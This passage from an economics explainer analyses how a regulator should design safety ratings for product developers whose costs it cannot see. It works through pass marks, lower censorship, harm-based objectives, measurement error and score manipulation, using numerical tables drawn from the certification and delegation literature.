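This is highest when 3q₀²/4 = 1, which gives a pass mark of 1.155 and an average quality of 0.770. The cutoff ability is 0.577, and a third of developers fall below it and invest nothing. The condition from the previous section holds as well. Two thirds of developers pass, spread over a bunching range 0.577 wide, so the average density is 1.155, and the density at the cutoff is 2 × 0.577, which is also 1.155. (The bunching range extends past ability 1, where there are no developers, and the average has to count that empty stretch.)

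Compared with full disclosure, excluding the weakest third of developers lowers average safety by 0.128, but getting the rest to build more raises it by 0.231. Even the most able developer builds more safety, 1.155 instead of 1.

If the regulator knew every developer's costs, it could set each one a mark of 2θ, and average quality would be 1.333. The best single mark gets less than a sixth of the way from 0.667 to that figure. Most of the shortfall comes from the profit that able developers keep. At a mark of 1.155, the most able developer spends 0.667, earns 1.155 and keeps 0.488, whereas it would keep nothing at its own mark of 2. Economists call this profit an information rent because the developer earns it only because the regulator cannot distinguish that developer from less able ones.

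The rent shrinks when abilities cluster near the top. Xiao works out the best mark for distributions in which the share of developers below ability θ is θᵃ, so a larger a puts more developers near the maximum ability of 1. The case above is a = 2. The best cutoff is (1 + a)^(−1/a), and the best mark is twice that. Xiao's range of abilities starts slightly above 0, but this doesn't change the best mark when a is greater than 1.

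| a | Average quality under full disclosure | Best pass mark | Developers who invest nothing | Average quality at the best mark | Average quality if costs were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.155 | 33% | 0.770 | 1.333 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 1.398 | 17% | 1.165 | 1.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.574 | 9% | 1.431 | 1.818 |

With a = 1, abilities are evenly spread and a pass mark of 1 gains nothing over full disclosure, as expected from the equal triangles. At a = 10, a pass mark gives the regulator more than half the gain it would get from knowing everyone's costs. A pass mark works best when developers are nearly alike, because one mark then suits most of them.

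These averages count every developer equally. If buyers mostly avoid products without a pass, the average safety of the products people use will be higher than the table suggests. But if the excluded firms still sell widely to people who ignore ratings, many products in use will have no investment in safety despite the average of 0.770, and a regulator worried about the worst products might not accept that.

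### When able developers are rare

Under the reverse distribution, with density 2(1−θ), the least able developers are the most common. The share of developers with ability above θ is (1−θ)², and average quality under full disclosure is 1/3.

A pass/fail rating with pass mark q₀ gives average safety of q₀(1 − q₀/2)². This average is highest at q₀ = 2/3, where it is only 0.296 and five ninths of developers give up. The regulator would do better to publish everything.

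Lower censorship does somewhat better than pass/fail at the same mark, because the ablest developers continue to build above it. With a mark of 2/3 it gives 0.309. But it still falls short of full disclosure, and this is true of every mark. For any q₀ up to 1, average quality under lower censorship works out at

1/3 − q₀³/12.

When able developers are common, with density 2θ, average quality is 2/3 + q₀³/12. In both cases the pass mark shifts quality from less able to more able developers in the same way, and whether this raises or lowers the average depends on whether there are more developers at the top or the bottom of the ability scale.

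The best mark here is zero only because abilities start at zero. If no developer had ability below 0.1 and the rest were distributed as before, average quality would be 0.4 under full disclosure, and a mark of 0.2 would raise it to about 0.411. Every developer would meet this mark, but only those with abilities between 0.1 and 0.2 would have to do more than under full disclosure. The gain is small because the mark is set for the weakest developers, who can't do much. It serves as a minimum, and the regulator relies on exact publication to motivate the others.

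In many industries, most firms will probably have middling ability. Suppose the density rises linearly from 0 to a peak at ability 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 at ability 1. The best rule is then lower censorship with a mark of 0.773. About 30% of developers invest nothing, 60% build to the mark, and 10% exceed it. Average quality is 0.550, compared with 0.500 under full disclosure and 1 if costs were known. The best pass/fail rating has a slightly higher mark, 0.816, and gives an average quality of 0.544. Most of the gain over full disclosure therefore comes from having a pass mark, and publishing exact quality above it adds only 0.006.

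### Getting the pass mark wrong

When there is one developer of known ability, setting the mark slightly above 2θ makes it invest nothing. With many developers of different ability, a small error in the mark loses only the investment of those near the cutoff. The table again uses the density 2θ for ability, for which the best mark is 1.155 and full disclosure gives an average investment of 0.667.

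| Pass mark | Developers who invest nothing | Average quality, lower censorship | Average quality, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.677 | 0.469 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.709 | 0.672 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1.155 | 33% | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| 1.3 | 42% | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| 1.6 | 64% | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The choice of mark hardly matters between 1 and 1.3, and a mark that is 5% too high lowers average quality by only 0.003. But at a mark of 1.6, almost two thirds of developers give up and average quality falls to 0.576, which is worse than under full disclosure. A mark of about 1.48 gives the same average quality as full disclosure.

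A regulator that consulted only the leading firms could easily set the standard at 1.6. A developer of ability 1 would accept that standard and keep 0.32, and it might truthfully report that the standard is demanding but achievable. Developers with abilities below 0.8 would find it unprofitable, and they are the least likely to be consulted.

A mark set too low does less damage under lower censorship, which publishes exact quality above the mark, than under a pass/fail rating. In this example, lower censorship never does worse than full disclosure as long as the mark is 1 or less. A pass/fail rating does worse than full disclosure when the mark is below about 0.79, because able developers stop at the mark. A regulator unsure where to set the mark therefore has a reason to choose lower censorship, even in a market where pass/fail would be just as good with the right mark.

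The regulator may also misjudge developers' abilities. If it sets a mark of 1.155 and every developer is 20% less able than it thought, average quality is 0.553, slightly above the 0.533 that full disclosure would give. If they are 25% less able, average quality is 0.470, and the regulator would have done better to publish everything, which would give 0.500. The results are the same if developers are as able as expected but buyers pay for only 80% or 75% of the value of safety.

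A mistake about the shape of the distribution does more harm. If the regulator sets a mark of 1.155 because it believes the density is 2θ, but the density is really 2(1−θ), average quality is 0.206, compared with 0.333 under full disclosure. Relative to full disclosure, the mark raises average quality by 0.103 if the regulator is right and lowers it by 0.127 if it is wrong, so the regulator should be at least 55% sure that able developers are more common before using it.

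### More than two grades

If the density has a single peak, lower censorship is always the best rule without randomness, but otherwise another rule may be better. Some industries may have a density with two peaks because they consist of a group of strong developers and a group of weak ones, with few in between. Xiao finds that in such cases the best rule without randomness can be a scale of fail, low pass and high pass, and cites evidence that ability among squadrons at the United States Air Force Academy has a two-peaked distribution.

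An extreme case shows when the low pass is worth having. Suppose 60% of developers have ability 0.3 and 40% have ability 1.

- Full disclosure gives an average quality of 0.58.
- A single mark of 2 excludes the weaker developers and gives 0.80.
- Lower censorship with a mark of 0.6, which both groups can meet, gives 0.76.
- A low pass at 0.6 and a high pass at 1.4 give 0.92.

The mark for the high pass cannot exceed 1.4, because above that an able developer would prefer the low pass. The low pass earns it 0.6 at a cost of 0.18, leaving 0.42, the same as it keeps at 1.4. Without the low pass, the regulator could set a single mark of 2, so offering the low pass gains 0.6 from each weak developer and loses 0.6 from each able one. This is worthwhile here because there are more weak developers. If the shares were reversed, a single mark of 2 would give 1.20 and the two-grade scale only 1.08.

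### Why a menu of tests adds nothing

The regulator might try to learn each developer's ability by letting developers choose among several tests, such as a basic test with a mark of 0.6 and an advanced test with a mark of 2. In the market just described, each group would then have a test set at the highest mark it can accept, just as it would if the regulator knew everyone's costs.

But the able developers would not take the advanced test, because it would leave them with no profit, while the basic test leaves them with 0.42. To attract them, the regulator would have to lower the advanced mark to 1.4. The two tests would then produce the same qualities and rewards as the single test with a low pass and a high pass.

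Xiao shows that, in general, a single well-designed test can achieve anything a menu of tests can, even when ratings are random. A developer cares about which qualities are available and what reward each one brings. Adding tests to a menu only adds combinations of quality and reward, and every developer can choose any of them. A single test can offer the same combinations, because each developer's quality already determines its result. In this model buyers pay for quality, so anything they might learn about a developer's ability from its choice of test has no value to them.

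The result depends on all the tests being free or having the same flat fee, because fees that varied by test would amount to motivating developers with payments.

### The link to delegation

Zapechelnyuk compares the regulator to a manager who limits the options of a subordinate who knows something the manager doesn't, just as the developer here knows its own costs. Economists have studied the manager's problem since a 1984 paper by Bengt Holmström. The comparison is exact for rules without randomness, because each of them amounts to a list of qualities that earn credit, and any such list can be turned into a rule.

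The developer can also refuse every option and invest nothing. In delegation problems without this outside option, a manager can make everyone meet a high standard by removing the easier choices. Here, a high standard leads some developers to invest nothing, and they form the exclusion group.

A pass/fail rating corresponds to a take-it-or-leave-it offer in a delegation problem, and lower censorship corresponds to threshold delegation, in which the subordinate may choose anything above a minimum. Results about one problem therefore apply to the other, so Xiao's conditions for the two ratings are also the conditions under which a manager should make a single offer or set a minimum.

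*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) studies a similar problem outside certification, the regulation of a monopolist that can choose not to operate. The regulator limits the firm's price without knowing its costs. A tighter limit helps consumers if the firm stays in business, but it may drive out a high-cost firm. The paper also shows that choosing what a person is allowed to do is generally equivalent to choosing what that person is allowed to know. This differs from the equivalence behind safety ratings, where the regulator limits what buyers know and so limits which choices are worthwhile for the developer.

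Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, consider a proposer who needs the consent of someone with a veto but does not know which proposals that person will accept. The proposer can offer a range of options, and the person with the veto can choose one or keep the status quo. They find that offering everything above a threshold, the counterpart of lower censorship, is not always best. If the density of the veto holder's types falls and then rises, so that middling types are the rarest, the proposer may do better to offer all the small changes and one large one, with nothing in between. The corresponding safety rating would publish exact quality for modest products, give no credit for further improvement over a wide range, and then award a single top grade.

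*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) extends the analysis to decisions with several dimensions, and also uses veto bargaining and monopoly regulation as examples of an outside option. Multidimensional decisions are closer to real safety ratings, since a product can be strong on one kind of safety and weak on another, while a single number q makes them interchangeable.

The regulator's problem is no longer equivalent to delegation when the rating is random. A developer's reward can then be higher or lower than its quality, so a list of permitted qualities doesn't describe everything the regulator can do.

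## What if the regulator cares about the least safe developer, or about costs?

When developers' costs are private, rating rules are usually judged by the average quality they produce. By that measure, one developer's fall from 0.5 to 0 is fully offset by another's rise from 0.5 to 1. This is a doubtful way to measure safety, because one unsafe product can cause most of the harm in a market.

Suppose abilities run evenly from 0.2 to 1 and costs are quadratic. Under full disclosure, each developer builds to a quality equal to its ability, and the average is 0.6. A regulator can raise this to 0.625 in two very different ways:

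- It can set a pass mark of 0.4 and publish exact quality above it. Every developer meets the mark. Those with abilities below 0.4 build to 0.4, and the rest build to their own ability.
- It can set a pass mark of 1. Developers with abilities below 0.5, who make up 37.5% of the market, give up and invest nothing. The others build to 1.

Xiao shows that when abilities are evenly spread, every mark between these two gives the same average, so a regulator that looks only at the average has no reason to prefer one to the other.

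Now suppose a product of quality q causes harm of (1−q)². A product of quality 1 is harmless, and improving a very unsafe product prevents more harm than improving a fairly safe one by the same amount.

| Rule | Average quality | Lowest quality | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.600 | 0.2 | 0.213 |
| Lower censorship, mark 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.180 |
| Lower censorship, mark 0.6 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.212 |
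| Lower censorship, mark 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.273 |
| Lower censorship, mark 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Pass/fail, mark 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.4 | 0.360 |

The strict mark causes more than twice as much harm as the lenient one, and much more than full disclosure. With this measure, expected harm equals the square of the average shortfall from 1, plus the variance of quality. The average shortfall is 0.375 under both marks, which contributes 0.141. The variance adds 0.039 under the lenient mark of 0.4 and 0.234 under the strict mark of 1, where every product has a quality of either 0 or 1.

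If harm is more concentrated in the worst products, the gap widens. With harm of (1−q)⁴, the figures are 0.052 for the mark of 0.4, 0.082 for full disclosure and still 0.375 for the mark of 1.

These figures are for the case where people use failing products as much as any others. If failing products lost more than 43% of their users, and those people used nothing instead, the strict mark would cause less harm than full disclosure. It would cause less harm than the mark of 0.4 only if failing products lost more than 52%.

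The strict mark can also increase expected harm where it raises average quality. In the market with density 2θ on abilities from 0 to 1, a mark of 1 raises average quality from 0.667 to 0.750, but it also raises expected harm from 0.167 to 0.250. The mark that minimizes harm is 0.5, less than half the 1.155 that maximizes average quality, and it reduces harm only slightly, to 0.161.

### The highest mark that excludes nobody

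Let θ₁ be the lowest ability in the market. A pass mark q₀ excludes nobody if the developer with this ability at least breaks even, which means that the cutoff ability is no higher than θ₁:

c(q₀)/q₀ ≤ θ₁.

The left side rises with the mark, so the condition holds up to a single highest mark. With quadratic costs, that mark is 2θ₁, which is 0.4 in the example.

No rule without randomness can make the least able developer build quality above 2θ₁, because that developer would lose money. A regulator that cares only about the least safe product should therefore set the mark at 2θ₁, which is 0.4 in the table. It should also publish exact quality above the mark, which doesn't affect the least able developer but keeps the others from stopping at 0.4. In the table, harm is twice as high under a pass/fail rating with the same mark as it is with exact publication.

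The drawback is that the weakest developer determines the mark for everyone. Suppose that 2% of developers have ability 0.05 and the rest run evenly from 0.2 to 1 as before. The highest mark that excludes nobody is now 0.1. It has no effect on the other 98%, and expected harm is 0.225. A mark of 0.4 excludes the weakest 2% but reduces expected harm to 0.196. Between these two marks, a regulator that minimizes expected harm should choose 0.4 as long as the very weak developers make up less than about 15% of the market. A regulator concerned only with the worst product should choose 0.1 however few very weak developers there are.

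### Egalitarian school standards

Costrell studies this choice for schools that can award only a diploma. A policymaker who cares about students' total income raises the standard until the gains of those who still meet it no longer outweigh the losses of those who stop trying. An egalitarian policymaker values an extra dollar more for a poor student than for a rich one, so they give more weight to the students who stop trying and set a lower standard. Costrell finds that this also holds when policymakers care about students' leisure, even if they value it more than most students do.

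The same thing happens here under a pass/fail rating. The pass mark that maximizes average quality is 1, while the one that minimizes expected harm is 2/3, at which about 17% of developers give up. But expected harm at that mark is 0.259, higher than the 0.213 under full disclosure. A regulator in this market that wants to limit harm and cannot combine a pass mark with publishing exact quality above it should therefore publish exact quality for everyone, with no mark. This fits Costrell's finding that policymakers concerned only with the worst-off set very low standards, so that giving employers perfect information would raise total income whenever students differ at all.

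*The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings* (1998) reaches the opposite conclusion about egalitarians. In its model, a higher standard can raise the earnings of both the most and the least able workers, so an egalitarian planner may set a higher standard than one who maximizes income. This is probably because some fairly able people fail the higher standard, which makes employers think better of everyone without the credential. With safety ratings, buyers might pay more for unrated products if some fairly good developers failed, but this would not make the weakest developers' products safer. In Xiao's model, failing developers invest nothing, so buyers have no reason to think better of them.

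### Counting the developers' costs

A regulator may also care about what developers spend, for example because buyers end up paying for it or because the money has other uses. Xiao considers a regulator that values quality minus a fraction α (alpha) of the developer's cost:

q − αc(q)/θ, with α between 0 and 1.

If α, the weight on costs, is 0, the regulator maximizes average quality. In the evenly spread market, that regulator is indifferent between marks of 0.4 and 1. Developers there spend 0.300 on average under full disclosure, 0.332 with a mark of 0.4 and 0.433 with a mark of 1, so a regulator that puts any positive weight on costs prefers the lower mark. If α is above 0.19, the regulator also prefers full disclosure to a mark of 1.

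Xiao handles such goals by replacing the ability density with an adjusted one, the "virtual density". The regulator can then choose its rule as if it were maximizing average quality in a market with that density. The derivation has three steps:

1. Under a rule without randomness, the reward equals quality, so a developer's profit is q − c(q)/θ. The regulator's goal is therefore the same as (1 − α) times quality plus α times profit.
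2. The profit of a developer with ability x is the area under the quality curve up to x, divided by x. Raising the curve at some ability θ therefore raises the profit of every developer abler than θ, in proportion to 1/x.
3. Adding up the effects on quality and on profits gives the weight on quality at ability θ:

φ(θ) = (1 − α)f(θ) + α∫f(x)/x dx, with the integral running from θ to the highest ability.

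The first term is the ordinary density, scaled down. The second term measures how many abler developers would profit, so it is largest at the bottom of the range and falls to zero at the top. The earlier results apply with φ in place of f. If φ has a single peak, lower censorship is the best non-random rule. If φ falls throughout, the best mark is low enough for every developer to meet. As α rises, the second term matters more, so φ is more likely to fall with ability and the case for a strict mark weakens.

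Xiao shows that under a condition on the density, lower censorship stays optimal for every α and the best mark falls as α rises. The condition is that the percentage fall in density for each 1% rise in ability never shrinks as ability increases. Many standard distributions satisfy it, including the lognormal wherever its density is falling.

In the evenly spread market, the best mark can be worked out directly. Consider a mark m between 0.2 and 0.4, which everyone meets. Raising it slightly adds one unit of quality per unit of increase for each developer at the mark, and costs a developer of ability θ an extra m/θ. The regulator should stop when the quality gained, summed over abilities from 0.2 to m, equals α times the extra cost:

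m − 0.2 = αm ln(m/0.2).

| Weight on costs (α) | Best pass mark |
|---|---|
| 0 | any mark from 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0.20 |

The mark stays at 0.4 until α reaches about 0.72, because the regulator wants higher quality from the weakest developers but cannot get it without excluding some of them. Beyond that point, the extra spending matters more to the regulator than the extra quality. A mark of 0.2 has no effect, because even the least able developer would build to 0.2 under full disclosure.

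The mark falls towards full disclosure because a regulator with α = 1 wants what the developer wants, which is quality minus its full cost. When buyers see everything, developers already choose the best balance between the two, so a mark can only push them past it. Exclusion matters less as α rises. A developer that is just willing to meet the mark makes no profit, so its product is worth what it cost. A regulator that counts costs in full therefore loses nothing when that developer gives up. Costrell similarly argues that policymakers who adopt students' own preferences don't mind whether a student at the margin graduates, because the student doesn't mind either.

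With density 2θ, the best mark falls from 1.155 at α = 0 to 1.10 at α = 0.25, and approaches 1 as α approaches one half. Above one half, φ falls with ability and the regulator should publish everything. Two regulators that differ only slightly over how much costs matter could therefore choose completely different ratings if one has α just below one half and the other just above.

The harm example belongs to the same family, because minimizing (1−q)² is the same as maximizing 2q − q², which is twice quality minus twice c(q). The subtracted term looks like a cost, but here it represents the shrinking benefit of further safety. Xiao's formula for this wider class gives a virtual density of 5(1−θ) for the evenly spread abilities. This density falls across the whole range, so no rule without randomness does better than lower censorship with a mark that everyone meets. The highest such mark is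 0.4. If the regulator instead gives extra weight to the quality of less able developers, Xiao finds that a random rating can do better still.

Protecting the weakest developer's profits and making its product safe require different rules. In the example, the developer with ability 0.2 makes a profit of 0.1 under full disclosure. A mark of 0.4 makes its product twice as safe but leaves it no profit. Saeedi and Shourideh work out a case where results are partly random, half of the firms have high costs, and the rating's designer wants to maximize those firms' payoff. The best rating reveals very low and very high scores exactly and gives all scores in between the same result. This shared result covers roughly the 6th to the 71st percentile of scores when high-cost firms' costs are 1.5 times those of the others, and roughly the 1st to the 78th when they are 2.5 times as high. The designer is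 willing to reveal less because giving these scores the same result shifts some of the market's reward from low-cost to high-cost firms.

### Keeping failing products off the market

Xiao describes quality assurance (Zapechelnyuk's name for lower censorship) as effectively keeping products below the standard off the market. In the basic model, withholding a rating and banning the product have the same effect on investment. A failing developer earns nothing either way, so the same developers give up and the rest build to the same quality.

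The difference matters for harm because people may still use a product whose reward is zero, even though buyers pay nothing for it. The developer might give it away or sell it to customers who never look at ratings, and bystanders have no say. With a mark of 1, the 0.375 of expected harm comes entirely from failing products. Banning them would remove all of it, so the mark that looked worst would become the safest in the table.

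Banning unrated products also helps when products that fail could still earn something, because those earnings lower the highest pass mark that developers will accept. For a developer of ability 0.2, earnings of 0.1 from an unrated product lower that mark from 0.4 to 0.2, which achieves nothing beyond full disclosure. A ban cuts those earnings to zero, so the developer will accept 0.4 again.

A regulator that only publishes ratings needs accurate tests and attentive buyers. But to ban products, it also needs the legal authority to stop a sale that both sides want, and a way to find sellers that never applied for a rating. In a study of international trade, Macedoni similarly distinguishes minimum quality standards, which force the lowest-quality firms out, from certification, which lets firms pay a fixed cost to show that they exceed a threshold. Macedoni finds that either can improve welfare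 if the resulting rise in prices is small enough.

A regulator cannot decide how strict a ban should be from harm alone, because a market with no products has no harm. Suppose each product is worth B to its users apart from its safety, and users of a banned product get nothing in its place. Compared with a mark of 0.4, a ban on products below 1 reduces harm by 0.18 and value to users by 0.375B. Ignoring developers' spending, the ban is better only if B is below 0.48. If the remaining developers can serve the customers of those that leave, the loss is smaller and the case for a ban is stronger.

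Some buyers would also have preferred a cheaper, less safe product. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) compares licensing, which requires professionals to have a minimum amount of training, with certification, which only tells consumers how much training professionals have. Under either policy, consumers who care a lot about quality tend to gain, and those who care little about it tend to lose. Shapiro finds that licensing may raise total surplus when consumers cannot observe what sellers have invested. That argument for a ban is weaker where a regulator can measure safety and publish the result. The stronger argument there is that unsafe products can harm people who neither buy them nor read their ratings.

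## What happens when the rating measures safety badly?

In the models so far, a developer's spending determined its product's safety exactly, and the regulator's test measured that safety without error. In practice, a car maker can spend heavily on brakes and still ship a bad batch, an inspector can visit on an unusually good day, and a firm that knows the test can prepare for it instead of making its product safer. These problems weaken pass marks most, because a pass mark gives developers an incentive through the sharp difference between just meeting it and just missing it.

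### When spending only improves the odds

*Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) studies effort that makes a good outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. In a simple version, a product is either safe or unsafe, and the developer chooses the probability e that it is safe. Suppose choosing e costs the developer e²/(2θ), where θ is the developer's ability and is below 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the probability that the product is safe given its rating.

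A slightly higher e costs e/θ per unit and replaces some unsafe products with safe ones. The developer therefore stops where

e/θ = expected reward for a safe product − expected reward for an unsafe one.

The right side is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the rating always shows buyers which products are safe. Full disclosure therefore produces the most effort, e = θ. If θ is 0.5 and the test passes every safe product but also 10% of unsafe ones, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.39, because passing is worth less and an unsafe product may pass anyway.

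In the exact model, a pass mark could double quality because a developer that fell slightly short earned nothing. Here the regulator can't make that threat, because a developer that halves its effort still produces a safe product half as often as before, and that product looks the same as one from a developer that tried hard.

Coarse ratings can still work better than detailed ones if buyers don't pay in proportion to safety. Boleslavsky and Kim consider a buyer who can only accept or reject. Suppose a sale earns the developer 1, effort e costs e²/2, and the buyer accepts any product with an expected value of at least 0.5. For effort between 0 and 1, the chances lie proportionally between those in the two rows below.

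| | Unsafe | Fairly safe | Very safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with no effort | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance with full effort | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Value to the buyer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Under full disclosure, only very safe products sell. Full effort raises the chance of a sale by 35 percentage points, so the developer chooses e = 0.35. If the regulator instead gives the same pass to fairly safe and very safe products, buyers accept every product that passes, because the average value of these products is about 0.68. Full effort now raises the chance of a sale by 60 points, so the developer chooses e = 0.6, and the share of unsafe products falls from 59% to 44%. If buyers paid the expected value of each product, effort would be higher under full disclosure (0.45) than under the pass (0.40).

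The need to motivate effort also limits how lenient a rater can be. In Boleslavsky and Kim's opening example, a school wants its students hired, and employers hire anyone who is at least 50% likely to be skilled. If 30% of students are skilled regardless of effort, the school gives the good grade to all of them and to three sevenths of the unskilled. If students can become skilled only through hard work, the school can give the good grade to at most a third of the unskilled. If it gave the good grade to more of them, students would rather shirk and hope to get it anyway.

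### When effort makes results more or less risky

Saeedi and Shourideh's case for full disclosure assumes that extra effort makes good results steadily more likely relative to bad ones. But maintenance, for example, tends to make results more consistent, so very bad and very good ones both become rarer. For such work, they find that the best rating reveals low results exactly and gives all high results the same grade.

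Suppose that without effort, a product's quality is 0 with probability 30%, 1 with probability 40% and 2 with probability 30%. Effort e costs e²/2 and turns a fraction e of both the 0s and the 2s into 1s. Average quality is 1 whatever the developer does, so under full disclosure the developer makes no effort. If the rating shows only whether quality is above 0, a pass earns more than 1 and effort makes a pass more likely. The developer then chooses e = 0.37, and the share of products with quality 0 falls from 30% to 19%. The pass/fail rating works here because it removes the extra reward for a quality of 2, which effort makes less likely.

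More effort on innovative work can make both breakthroughs and failures more likely. The best rating system is then lower censorship, which gives the lowest results one shared rating and discloses the rest. In Saeedi and Shourideh's example, results follow a normal distribution whose mean is the developer's effort and whose standard deviation is k times that effort. Effort costs half its square, so the developer chooses an effort of 1 under full disclosure. With k = 1, effort peaks at about 1.22, when the lowest 56% of results share one rating. With k = 4, the best system pools the lowest 75%.

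A regulator worried about disasters should be careful with this result, because the rating raises effort by removing the penalty for very bad outcomes, and the extra effort makes those outcomes more common.

### A pass mark with measurement error

Suppose developers control quality exactly, but the test measures it as true quality plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. Five developers, with abilities 0.3, 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 and 1, face a pass/fail rating with a pass mark of 1. Buyers again pay a price equal to the average quality of the developers who get each result. The table gives each developer's quality when the error's standard deviation is 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

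| Ability | Exact test | Typical error 0.1 | Typical error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Measurement error widens the gap between strong and weak developers. The weakest developer is too far from the mark for the error to matter. Under an exact test, the developer of ability 0.55 could just meet the mark, with a profit of 0.09. With a typical error of 0.1, it would have to build to about 1.12 and would still fail 12% of the time, so it gives up. The abler developers build a safety margin, because they would lose most of their reward if they missed the mark through bad luck.

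At the smaller error, the average is about what full disclosure would give with an exact test (0.68), so the pass mark no longer has an advantage. At the larger error, even the developer of ability 0.85 fails 17% of the time, although its product is well above the mark. Buyers know that some failing products are good, so they pay 0.11 for a product that fails, which weakens the incentive further.

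Buyers can no longer infer from a pass that quality is exactly 1, because products of several qualities pass and a few good ones fail.

The problem is worse if buyers know a developer's ability. If they are sure that it builds to quality 1, they will blame the test for a failure and pay 1 anyway. The developer then has no reason to build to 1, so the belief cannot be right. Buyers can be both certain and correct only if they expect the developer to invest nothing. This kind of test error also makes it possible that no developer invests, even when abilities are private. If buyers assume that every pass is a mistake, they pay nothing for a product that passes, so developers have no reason to invest and the assumption is correct. An exact test rules this out because a pass guarantees a minimum quality.

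Rating errors do much less damage when their size is limited. Suppose the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between -0.2 and 0.2. If the regulator sets the mark at 0.8, developers with abilities of at least 0.5 build to 1, where they are certain to pass, and buyers again know what a pass means. A regulator that wants to use a strict mark should therefore try to eliminate large errors, for example by retesting products that fail narrowly.

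### When developers can manipulate the score

So far the errors have been accidental. Saeedi and Shourideh considered deliberate ones in a 2023 version of their paper. The developer sees how its product turned out and can then pay to make the rater see a different score. The cost per point is fixed for small distortions and may be higher for larger ones.

A pass mark is especially vulnerable to developers inflating their scores. Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each point of inflation costs 0.8, and the pass mark is 0.5. If everyone were honest, a pass would be worth 0.75 and a fail 0.25. Even a developer with a score of 0 would then gain 0.5 by spending 0.4 to reach the mark, so every developer would pass and buyers would learn nothing from a pass. Publishing exact scores doesn't prevent manipulation either, because each extra point brings in 1 and costs only 0.8.

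Saeedi and Shourideh's solution is to publish the exact score with probability 0.8 and otherwise a blank result that gives no information about the product. An extra point then raises the expected reward by 0.8, which equals the cost of faking it, so developers gain nothing by inflating their scores. The rule also weakens the incentive for real improvement, which earns only 0.8 per point. They show that this rule is optimal when inflation is costly enough. When inflation costs less, the best rating allows some manipulation.

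More generally, they find that the expected reward should never jump as the true score rises, because a jump gives anyone scoring just below it a reason to manipulate the rating. This rules out ordinary grade bands. Wherever the regulator holds back some information, it has to do so randomly, and they call rating uncertainty "a fairly robust feature" of the best systems. They suggest that credit scores work somewhat like this, since borrowers know roughly what raises a score but not the formula or the cutoffs.

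Saeedi and Shourideh find that, under some further assumptions about how results are distributed, a regulator should publish more information as manipulation gets easier. Developers manipulate more when it is easier, so the regulator has to make rewards vary more with the score to sustain the same real effort. Under the best rating, the regulator publishes middle scores exactly and randomizes only at the extremes. The range of scores it publishes exactly widens as manipulation gets easier.

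In the 2026 version of the paper, the developer divides its effort between real improvement and window dressing before it knows the result. The best ratings in that model merge either the low scores or the high ones, with no randomness. Which scores to merge depends on how window dressing changes them. Suppose window dressing takes less effort than real improvement to raise the average score. If it adds about the same amount to every score, while real improvement sometimes produces outstanding results, the regulator should publish high scores exactly and merge the low ones. If window dressing mainly produces more extreme scores, the regulator should merge the high ones. A regulator choosing between the paper's two models needs to know whether developers can adjust a score after seeing it or can only prepare for the test in advance.

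Saeedi and Shourideh contrast their work with two models of manipulation that leave out the incentive to improve. In *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), the test is meant to help an uninformed person decide more accurately. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025), people manipulate several indicators, which makes their quality harder to predict.

Developers can also game a threshold by taking risks. Boleslavsky and Kim describe a 2017 paper by Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels on an employee who sees an interim result and can then gamble with it. An employee who has a result of 0.9 and gets a bonus at 1 could take a bet that ends at either 0.8 or 1. If the employee doesn't mind risk, the best contract pays the same amount for each unit of output, which removes any reason to gamble. Full disclosure has a similar effect when buyers pay a price equal to the quality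 they see.

### Rating what developers do or what they achieve

If results are noisy or easy to fake, a regulator might prefer to rate inputs such as safety staff, training and procedures. Existing certificates rate results, inputs or both. Camboni and Carnehl note that Energy Star tests the finished appliance, while ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, certifies documented procedures and audits. Similarly, organic certification assesses farming practices rather than the produce. LEED, a rating for buildings, combines performance benchmarks with design and construction practices.

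Camboni and Carnehl argue that testing inputs can work better than testing outputs, even when the regulator can measure both perfectly. An output test lets productive firms "coast on their talent" because they can pass with little effort, even though their effort would add the most quality. An input test requires the same effort from every firm.

Suppose half of developers get 1 unit of quality from each unit of effort and the other half get 1.4. Effort costs a developer half the square of the amount, and buyers pay a price equal to the average quality of products that pass. The table compares four pass/fail tests.

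| To pass, a developer needs | Quality, less productive | Quality, more productive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Effort of 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 2.88 |
| Effort of 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.40 |
| Quality of 3, or quality and effort of 2.3 | 2.3 | 3 | 2.65 |

An effort requirement of 2.4 gives the highest average, but only if buyers have the right beliefs. Meeting it costs 2.88, which is also what a pass is worth if both types of developer pass. If buyers suspect that only the less productive developers would pass, they will pay just 2.4. Then no developer meets the requirement, so buyers never see a passing product that would correct their mistake. A quality requirement avoids this problem because it guarantees a minimum value for a pass. If the requirement covers only effort, the highest level that developers will still meet when buyers are this pessimistic is 2.

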